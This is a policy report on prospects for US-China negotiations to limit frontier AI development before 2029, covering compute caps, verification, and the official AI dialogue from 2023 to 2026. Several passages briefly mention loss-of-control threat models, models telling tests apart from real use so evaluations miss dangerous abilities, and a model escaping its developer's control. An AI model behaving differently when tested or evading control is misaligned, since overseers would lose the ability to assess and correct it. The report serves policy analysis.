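# Prospects for US-China negotiations limiting advanced AI development before 2029

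## The technology, the two governments and the deadline

The United States and China are home to most of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). During 2026 their governments opened an official dialogue about the dangers of AI, and in September Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But as of early December 2026, the two governments had not announced negotiations to limit how far or how fast their own companies may develop AI. Some researchers want them to start. This report considers how likely the governments are to formally begin such negotiations before 1 January 2029.

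### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas older programs did one job. Models gain these abilities through training instead of being programmed with them by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model learns patterns from very large datasets as an algorithm corrects its mistakes by adjusting the strengths of its internal connections, called weights. A finished model is essentially a file of weights, which anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run. A model is "open-weight" if its developer publishes the file.

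Training takes data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives 10^26 FLOP as the standard level at which a training run attracts extra scrutiny, and adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year.

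A government could in principle restrict any of these ingredients, but data, algorithms and finished models are hard to contain because they travel as files and ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for starting with chips instead. A frontier data centre needs thousands of them and a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, which is not possible with an algorithm once someone has published it. Officials can count chips and measure how much work they do. Very few firms make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names the main suppliers: TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth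 memory that AI chips require.

Another reason proposals for limits concentrate on training is that restraint is much easier before it than after. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. Once a dangerous model exists, a state may also be unable to convince its rival that it has deleted every copy. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that rules about large data centres would miss some small, specialised systems that could be dangerous without using much compute.

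### What a limit on development could be

The most concrete proposals cap training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty built around such a cap. Scher and Abecassis, like Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leaves smaller runs alone. The limit is strict enough that, by their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted compute. Other proposals are looser. The caps that Koopmanschap and Barten list run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range, so two governments could agree on a cap in principle and still be very far apart on its level.

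Even a strict cap on compute does not stop progress by itself. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under a fixed cap. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model today takes a hundred times the permitted compute. If research continues unhindered, an equally able model would fit under the same cap in about four years at the slow rate, and in little more than one year at the fast rate.

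For this reason, Scher and colleagues add restrictions on research into better algorithms. A narrower rule would cover AI that does AI research. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that advanced models increasingly help develop their successors, and that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a model improves itself without human help. Barnett would count such a model as dangerous even if it could do no direct harm, because it could speed up algorithmic progress just by running.

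A limit could also be based on what a model can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses an example in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 when models reach the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited data centres. A capability threshold like this is closer to what governments fear than a count of operations is, but capabilities are hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss dangerous abilities.

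The most ambitious limits would slow or halt frontier development as a whole, usually to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation and not a prediction, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) calls the mechanism a "verified slowdown", which would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

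According to the White House, as CBS News reported, Trump and Xi agreed in September to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and US agencies now write "SI" for all kinds of AI. Except when quoting officials, this report uses "superintelligence" only in the narrower sense.

Barnett argues that slowing, steering and halting AI development all require largely the same ability to monitor chips and training, at least where governments want high assurance. If he is right, negotiators who wanted only a modest limit would still have to solve most of the inspection problem, unless they accepted less certainty, for instance by relying on companies' own reports.

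### Why anyone proposes limits

The most radical argument for limits concerns loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Based on evidence up to December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. Scher and colleagues go much further, arguing that developers will probably not learn to give superintelligent systems reliably safe goals before building them, and that this could cause human extinction.

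Other worries are closer to ordinary security policy. Criminals or terrorists could use AI for cyberattacks or for help with biological weapons. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call this the turning point in reviving official talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the purpose of those talks was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. On the military side, Scher and colleagues warn that if AI weakened nuclear deterrence, a state could be tempted to strike first. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's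 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A government's reasons for restricting AI development depend on which of these dangers it fears. If it worries about terrorists, it can guard access to its models, and if it worries about automated war, it can require a human in the chain of command. Neither measure restricts development. With loss of control, however, the danger comes from building the system at all, and Scher and colleagues give this as the main motive for their proposed halt. A halt would also reduce the other dangers, as they note, but a government worried only about those has less drastic remedies. So far, the two governments' public statements have mostly concerned the dangers that these lesser remedies could address.

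The talks would have to include both countries because if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to a late 2025 estimate by Scher and colleagues. An agreement between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years, until a third developer caught up.

### The two countries in late 2026

The six-month estimate of the lag now looks too high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) compared models on a common index on 3 December 2026. The best publicly available model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that an earlier Anthropic model had reached 93 days before the comparison. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released in November, and it grows daily until the next release. Epoch AI, a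 research group with its own index, put the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at four months.

Both figures compare open models with closed ones, so they measure the gap between the countries only indirectly. They are a reasonable guide because, as MacCarthy and Schonander observe, Chinese developers release almost all their models openly. The bigger uncertainty is how capable the models are that companies have not released to the public. In July the US government was still restricting Mythos 5, which is more capable than the public Fable 5, to approved American users. Comparisons of public models leave out such systems, so the true American lead could well exceed three months.

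Washington has tried to widen the gap in compute through export controls, which restrict the sale to China, or the use by Chinese firms, of advanced chips and chip-making equipment. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, which AsiaOne describes as the second-tier product of the American company Nvidia. He also said that Chinese firms had ordered few of them while they built their own chips, in which he thought China was "probably many years behind". Bessent is hardly a neutral judge, but if he is even roughly right, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the AI frontier using chips that are years behind the best. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November extends the controls to overseas data centres that supply significant compute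 to Chinese companies.

That rule also shows that the president makes the decisions in Washington, and that in 2026 he has acted mainly through the Treasury. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for export controls, yet BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Bessent has voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips, but says that officials all follow Trump's instructions.

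Congress has less say over whether talks happen, because a president can open them without a vote. But it can change what he can offer, and some members want to write tougher chip controls into law. Members' views on talking to China do not follow party lines. When Semafor asked senators in May, Republican James Lankford supported a dialogue, while Democrat Richard Blumenthal feared it would end in the theft of American technology.

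Beijing is harder to read from outside. Xi has the final say. Bessent's counterpart is Vice-Premier He Lifeng, whom he met on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, might lead the Chinese side. His involvement would suggest that the talks carried political weight, but would not show that China wanted limits. In both capitals, a handful of people could start talks quickly or drop them just as easily.

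### The deadline and the estimate

The deadline, 1 January 2029, is about 25 months after early December 2026. It falls 19 days before the US presidential term ends, so one administration should be in charge for the whole period.

In mid-2026, 49 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gave a 9% chance that the US and China would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. Talks should be more likely than an agreement, because governments can negotiate for years without signing anything, but the forecast doesn't show how much more likely.

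There are also substantive reasons for the deadline. *AI 2040* puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing, and Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. On these timelines, talks that began in 2029 could come too late. Barnett worries that governments may lose the option of restraint without noticing, as chips spread and algorithms improve. A forecast is useful even to people who doubt these dates, because anyone who designs inspection methods or prepares a negotiating position has to judge whether officials will have a use for the work by 2028.

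Formal talks on limits would plausibly require three conditions at the same time. Both governments would have to believe that advanced AI threatens their own countries. The issue would have to rank high enough for both countries' leaders to spend time and political effort on it. And both governments would have to prefer cooperation on restraint to a race to develop AI faster than the other.

The estimate starts with the record of official contacts since 2023 and a definition of what would count as talks on limits. Earlier cases in which rival states came to negotiate over dangerous technologies give a base rate, which is then raised or lowered using evidence on each of the conditions and on which limits the two sides could verify. The calculation has to allow for correlation among the three probabilities, because a single event, such as a serious AI accident, could change all of them at once.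 Multiplying them as if they were independent would be misleading. The result can then be checked against published forecasts.

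## Official US-China talks on AI from 2023 to December 2026

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The two governments first agreed under President Joe Biden to hold talks specifically about AI. At the start of November 2023, both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI from a summit in Britain. Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November, but AI was a minor item there. Biden mainly wanted Chinese help against the fentanyl trade and a return to regular military contacts, most of which Beijing had cut off after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. Xi complained about export controls and investment restrictions.

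According to the White House summary of the meeting, the presidents affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between the governments. China's summary also listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the results. Neither summary gave a date, an agenda or participants for the talks. The presidents made no joint pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, though press reports before the meeting had predicted one.

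The talks took another six months to arrange. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi agreed in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold them that spring, and the delegations met in Geneva for one day, on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. The choice of a diplomat who worked on the United States, rather than a technology official, suggests that Beijing saw the talks as part of the general relationship, in which export controls were a standing grievance.

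The two sides' agendas, like their delegations, did not match. The Americans wanted to compare views on technical risks, and told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology restrictions. Chinese officials used the meeting to object to those restrictions and to argue that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The White House said that its delegation had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. Both governments described the exchange as constructive in their readouts, but they issued no joint statement and set no date for another session. Chinese officials mentioned a second round after Sullivan visited Beijing that August, but it never took place.

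The mismatch in personnel probably explains only part of the failure. A Chinese team of AI scientists would have had more to say about testing models, but it would still have raised the same complaint about chips, and the Americans would have refused to discuss it.

Biden and Xi got further on one narrow question when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, nine weeks before Biden's term ended. Renshaw and Hunnicutt, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, quote the White House statement, in which both presidents endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's readout contained the same commitment, which makes this the two countries' best-documented agreement on AI. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so both militaries remain free to put AI into early-warning, intelligence and communications systems, and it gives neither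 side a way to verify the other's compliance.

The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing the Lima statement. The talks did come first, but the press had predicted a pledge of this kind before the Woodside summit, half a year before the Geneva talks, and the presidents themselves announced the actual pledge. The Lima statement is therefore weak evidence that meetings of officials lead to agreements.

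### The lapse after Trump's return

Trump took office again in January 2025, and neither government revived the talks. At an AI summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned against heavy regulation, and the United States declined to sign a declaration that China signed. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October. China's official summary of the meeting listed AI among possible areas of cooperation, but the presidents arranged no talks about it. The governments did not formally discuss AI risks for two years after May 2024.

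At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of the official, or "Track 1", dialogue. A month later at the Munich Security Conference, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Neither spoke for the government, though both had ties to people who advise it.

### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no agenda. Bessent ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. Before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese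 ambassador in Washington, had said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off" and that he wanted a "race to the top" on safety. His remarks hinted at a broader aim than Bessent's, which was to keep models from non-state actors.

Chinese academics who wrote about the summit mostly recommended modest aims. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and instead proposed technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on Lima by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out detailed rules for assessing risk, but he thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept a place in compliance frameworks defined by the United States alone, a condition that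 recalls Geneva. On the American side, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

Bessent said in May that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they started after eighteen weeks. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the first session would take place shortly before Xi's planned visit to Washington and would cover the risks of frontier models and tensions caused by competition. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials thought safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government can want talks for that reason even if it doesn't want any restrictions.

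After their presidents agreed to talk, the two governments took six months to meet the first time, from Woodside to Geneva, and a little over four months the second time, from Beijing to the first session in September. Two cases are weak evidence, but if they are typical, a new negotiation that the presidents announced by the middle of 2028 would probably open before the end of that year.

The session took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one with Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The text of China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, at the end, which says only that the teams discussed it. Four days after the session, a Commerce Ministry spokesman called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic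 and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman said China would stay in close touch with the Americans through that mechanism.

Bessent used the meeting to promote the alert system for AI incidents. Lim and Kok say both sides proposed the system, but Stan (2026) says in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the Americans did. If Stan is right, it is unclear how much the Chinese wanted the system for its own sake.

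China was represented in New York by a vice-premier, who far outranks the Foreign Ministry department head it sent to Geneva. It is doubtful that the New York talks also involved more AI expertise. He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer all work on the economy and trade, and neither government has named any AI specialist who attended. The trade talks give AI a regular place on the calendar and the attention of senior officials, which the Biden-era dialogue never had. They also tie AI to tariffs, so a dispute over soybeans or rare earths could stop the AI talks as well.

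### The Washington summit and its two texts

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September and met with Trump in the Oval Office for about 90 minutes on the 24th. Late on the 25th, the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese State Council published its own list of results the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the AI passages from both documents together, and they match almost phrase for phrase.

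| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
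| The incident channel | An agreement to establish one "for SI incidents" | An agreement to establish one "for AI incidents" |
| The name of the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such item |

The two governments' texts have so much in common that the negotiators probably settled on one text, and each government then put in its own word for the technology. They plainly did not agree on that word as fully as the White House said. Before the fact sheet came out, Trump had written only that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). The full Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), does not mention a change of name and refers to AI throughout. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason for caution about any agreement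 that only one of the two governments has described.

The other differences are smaller. "Established" implies that the dialogue already existed, while "agree on the establishment" implies that it still had to be set up, though the translation could account for this. "By November" allows for a meeting before November, unlike "in November". Both texts call the coming exchange the "next" one, so both governments presumably count New York as the first.

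The two governments agreed to exchange views, which makes this a risk dialogue and not a negotiation about limits. The wording is softer than Woodside's in one respect, because the 2023 White House text referred to risks and to improving AI safety, while the 2026 texts pair risks with benefits. AI is seventh of the eight items in the Chinese list. The order may mean nothing, but the AI item is only three sentences long and does not name anyone responsible for carrying it out.

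Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The two militaries separately promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Xinhua's list does not connect the memorandum with AI, but the memorandum could matter if an AI system caused a scare between their forces.

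Outside judgments of the summit were lukewarm. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026), published hours before the fact sheet, described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Its full title adds that the two capitals "need a habit of talking". September was progress toward that modest aim because the two governments had met once on AI and promised to meet again within about two months, which they had not managed after Geneva.

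### What each side said about international rules

Two days before he received Xi, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI instead of reining it in, and would reject any global mechanism to control it. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on the morning of the talks he posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that this was China's position too, and added that "our guardrail" was the Department of Justice, meaning that he thought domestic law enforcement was enough.

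After the summit, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, set limits on the new dialogue. He wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on AI but would not let it "drift toward global governance", and he rejected "a globalist scheme of control". The administration had also asked the G20, the group of large economies, to stay out of governing AI. Read strictly, these objections concern worldwide bodies and rules, which a deal between two governments would not need. Neither Trump nor Kratsios explicitly ruled out such a deal, but Trump's wish to leave AI where it is suggests he would oppose restrictions of any kind.

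According to China's readout, Xi asked for more contact. He said the two countries might compete, "but they may cooperate even more", and that they could exchange views on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. He also said that "AI must be kept under human control". According to the same readout, Trump said that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and called for stronger cooperation. This seems inconsistent with his post a few hours earlier, and the White House had not published its own account by the next morning. He may well have said both things, since leaders are often warmer in a private meeting than on social media.

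Xi has also tried to build the kind of international body that Trump opposes. In July, 29 countries including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan signed an agreement with China to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Fortune (2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, saw it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement with allies on AI supply chains. If he is right, the organisation is partly a rival bloc and Chinese appeals for global coordination are partly a bid for influence, which gives American officials some reason to distrust them.

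Xi and Trump differed more in tone than in substance on limiting AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs, which is fair as a description of their tone. But both presidents, as Al Jazeera noted, had rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow development down. By China's own account, Xi said nothing in Washington that went beyond dialogue, human control and the prevention of misuse, and a government could do all of that while building models as fast as it liked. Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI where it is was self-serving, but he may have been right about the pace of development.

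### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American organisation. He said that the administration, on Trump's instructions, had begun a new round of dialogue with China on AI to protect both countries from its risks and to prevent misunderstandings between them. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, also reports him saying that the two governments were building direct channels so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He presented the talks as a way for two great powers to combine competition with responsible leadership.

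The one new element, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, was a plan by the two governments to exchange good practice in evaluating and testing advanced models. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and China does not seem to have confirmed the plan. If the plan is real, it moves the dialogue closer to the technical matters that the Americans wanted to discuss at Geneva. Shared testing methods would also be useful in any later agreement that depended on what models can do.

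Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence, presumably in his broad sense of the word, and shared a strong interest in it, but had not discussed a definition.

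No known official text contains the phrase "minimum guardrails". It would be important if one did, because guardrails could include restrictions on what companies build. There are also reasons to doubt the report that the phrase comes from. According to that report, the two presidents agreed to maintain a tariff truce that expires in January, but according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne two days later, they left the fate of the truce to their next meeting. Because the report may be wrong about tariffs, which dozens of journalists were following, it is weak evidence about AI. Even if the presidents used the phrase, nobody has said what the guardrails are.

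The statement about military AI has a better source, though still from only one side. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human taking part. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the commitment would work.

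The Shenzhen commitment is broader than the Lima one but less well documented. Lima covered only nuclear weapons, in a sentence that both governments published. Shenzhen also covers conventional forces, but the public knows of that commitment from a television interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said it had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why the two countries could agree to it, since neither has to give up a capability or build one more slowly. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The administration had also tightened its chip rules in the week of the summit.

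### The promised exchange and the incident channel

The governments had promised another dialogue for November, and whether they held it depends on what they meant by the word. In September, the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a story from the South Korean agency Yonhap, interpreted the promise as a reference to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi did discuss AI there, so on that reading the governments kept their promise. But a dialogue normally means a meeting of officials with an agenda, and on 17 November Bessent was still describing such talks as yet to come, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

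By early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session, and there was no public list of participants or readout. Officials could still have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, and Bessent's statement that a new round had begun might refer to contacts that remain private. Three months after New York, people outside the two governments do not know who is taking part in the dialogue, including whether China has again put generalists in charge or whether either side has brought in people who understand frontier models.

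This uncertainty matters more for the prospects of talks on limits than the missing communiqué does. A standing group of officials can prepare options between summits, and a president who changes his mind can refer the subject to it. A conversation between two presidents gives officials much less to build on. The Biden-era dialogue met once and then dissolved, and public evidence does not yet show that its successor has met more than once below the presidential level.

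The incident channel seems to be unfinished. On 10 November, Bessent said the governments were still building it. A week later, EconoTimes reported that neither had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. There have been no reports since of a test message or a real warning. The channel may exist in some basic form, since a telephone number and a duty officer on each side would be enough to start. Making it useful is harder, because each government would have to decide in advance which failures of its own companies' models to reveal to its main rival.

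Trump and Xi have another chance to clear this up in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, they will also have to use that meeting to settle the tariff cuts and the truce they left open in Shenzhen.

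## What counts as formal talks on limiting AI

In September 2026, Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report about the new dialogue. The headline was accurate, but going by what the two countries have made public, they have not agreed to start talks about limiting AI. A forecaster has to choose between predicting talks about AI and predicting talks about limiting it before estimating anything, because it is easy to stretch a vague definition afterwards to fit whatever happened.

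### Five steps from conversation to restraint

Contacts between the US and China on AI can go through five steps, from private conversations to working restrictions. Each step has a yes-or-no test that public evidence can usually settle.

| Step | Test | Reached by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial dialogue | Do experts from both countries meet about AI without speaking for their governments? | Yes |
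| Risk dialogue | Do officials exchange views or warnings about AI dangers on behalf of both governments? | Yes, in Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2026 |
| Talks on limits | Do officials of both governments negotiate restrictions on AI development that would apply in both countries? | No known case |
| Signed agreement | Have both governments signed a text that contains such restrictions? | No |
| Limits in force | Do the restrictions actually bind developers in both countries? | No |

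A dialogue is unofficial because of who takes part, whatever they discuss. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and called for red lines in AI development. Neither the US nor China has put such a bold subject on an official agenda, but the scientists could not make commitments on behalf of any government.

The line between a risk dialogue and talks on limits is harder to draw. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a negotiation as one side giving something up in return for action by the other. They want the new dialogue to avoid this and remain a regular exchange of information about testing models and reducing risks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, wants it to lead to agreements that would constrain AI development in China and, modestly, American capabilities. Officials who pursued that aim would be holding talks on limits.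 The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests something in between, in which the governments would define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and the theft of models. That would require bargaining, but mostly over how AI is used and who can get it. Whether talks count therefore depends on whether the governments are negotiating and whether they are negotiating about development.

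A treaty can also be signed long before it enters into force. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but neither has ratified it, and it is still not in force. Governments don't have to take the steps in order, either. For example, the US and Chinese presidents could announce a cap on AI training that nobody outside their offices knew they were discussing.

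### A rule for deciding

From here on, "talks on limits" means acknowledged negotiations between the US and Chinese governments whose agenda includes reciprocal restrictions on developing advanced AI. The event has happened if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The participants include people with authority to negotiate for each government. They may be the presidents themselves, and other countries may join.
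2. Both sides have accepted an agenda with at least one restriction on development that would apply to developers in both countries. Examples are a cap on training compute, a ceiling on capabilities, a ban on a type of AI research, or a pause.
3. Each government confirms the talks and their subject, in an official text or through a named official. If only one does, reports by two independent news organisations citing officials of the other government are enough.
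4. The first session takes place by 31 December 2028, and the evidence is public by 31 March 2029.

Talks count even if they fail. A single session that ended in disagreement over the level of a cap would be enough, but an announcement of future talks would not.

The third condition is strict because the two governments have described the same meeting differently before. In September, for example, they differed over the name of the technology. The condition will sometimes exclude real talks that one government prefers not to mention. Allowing three months for evidence means that a session held in the last days of 2028 can still count, and it gives the next US administration some time to confirm what the previous one did.

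### Hard cases

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the best-known past candidate. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* calls it an agreement, the first of its kind between the two countries. MacCarthy and Schonander say it was not a formal agreement, because neither president made his restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Under the rule, the statement does not count either way, because it covers who decides to fire a nuclear weapon, and a laboratory in either country could comply while training any model it liked. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions does not count for the same reason. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would not count either. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,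 proposed such a ban to the UN Security Council in September.

However, if the two presidents issued a Lima-style statement that neither country would train models above a certain size, it would meet the second condition. MacCarthy and Schonander might still object that each side would have held back anyway, but outsiders can rarely know whether that is true, whereas they can read a joint text.

Shared testing is harder to classify. In November, Bessent outlined an exchange of testing methods, which would cover unreleased models according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange doesn't count because it restricts nobody. Negotiating a requirement that every model pass certain tests before release would also fall short, because a company could still build stronger models and use them internally. It would count if a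 failed test also obliged the company to stop training.

Excluding talks about release restrictions is the most debatable part of the rule. A company that cannot sell a model has less reason to build a larger one, so a strict release requirement would probably slow development somewhat. But the same is true of many ordinary regulations, including liability law, and a definition that included everything that indirectly slows development would cover nearly any talks about AI policy. Talks about release are perhaps the most likely kind to fall just short of the definition before 2029. MacCarthy and Schonander, who oppose an arms-control approach, can imagine release restrictions entering the dialogue eventually, once the two sides have built some trust.

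The incident channel would let each government warn the other about events such as a model escaping its developer's control, but companies in both countries could continue their work. The channel would count under the rule only if the governments negotiated a duty to halt certain training after an alert.

BigGo Finance attributes the Shenzhen phrase "minimum guardrails" to an interview Trump gave to NBC, and reports that on the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Neither president has described what the guardrails would restrict, so no such restriction can be on an agreed agenda. The classification would change if a later text contained a training cap.

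Chip controls hold back Chinese developers, but they aren't a negotiated limit on development, because the United States imposes them on its own and they restrict only one side. Roytburg reports that looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Granting them in exchange for, say, rare earths would give Chinese companies more compute rather than limit development. The trade talks may not cover such a deal anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted after the Beijing summit that the new Board of Trade seemed to cover only "non-sensitive goods", which would leave out advanced chips and AI.

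The setting doesn't matter under the rule. The New York session was a risk dialogue even though it was part of the trade consultations. If American negotiators at a tariff meeting offered China better chips in return for a cap on training in both countries, talks on limits would have begun. An offer in return for a cap on China alone would not count, because the restriction would not be reciprocal.

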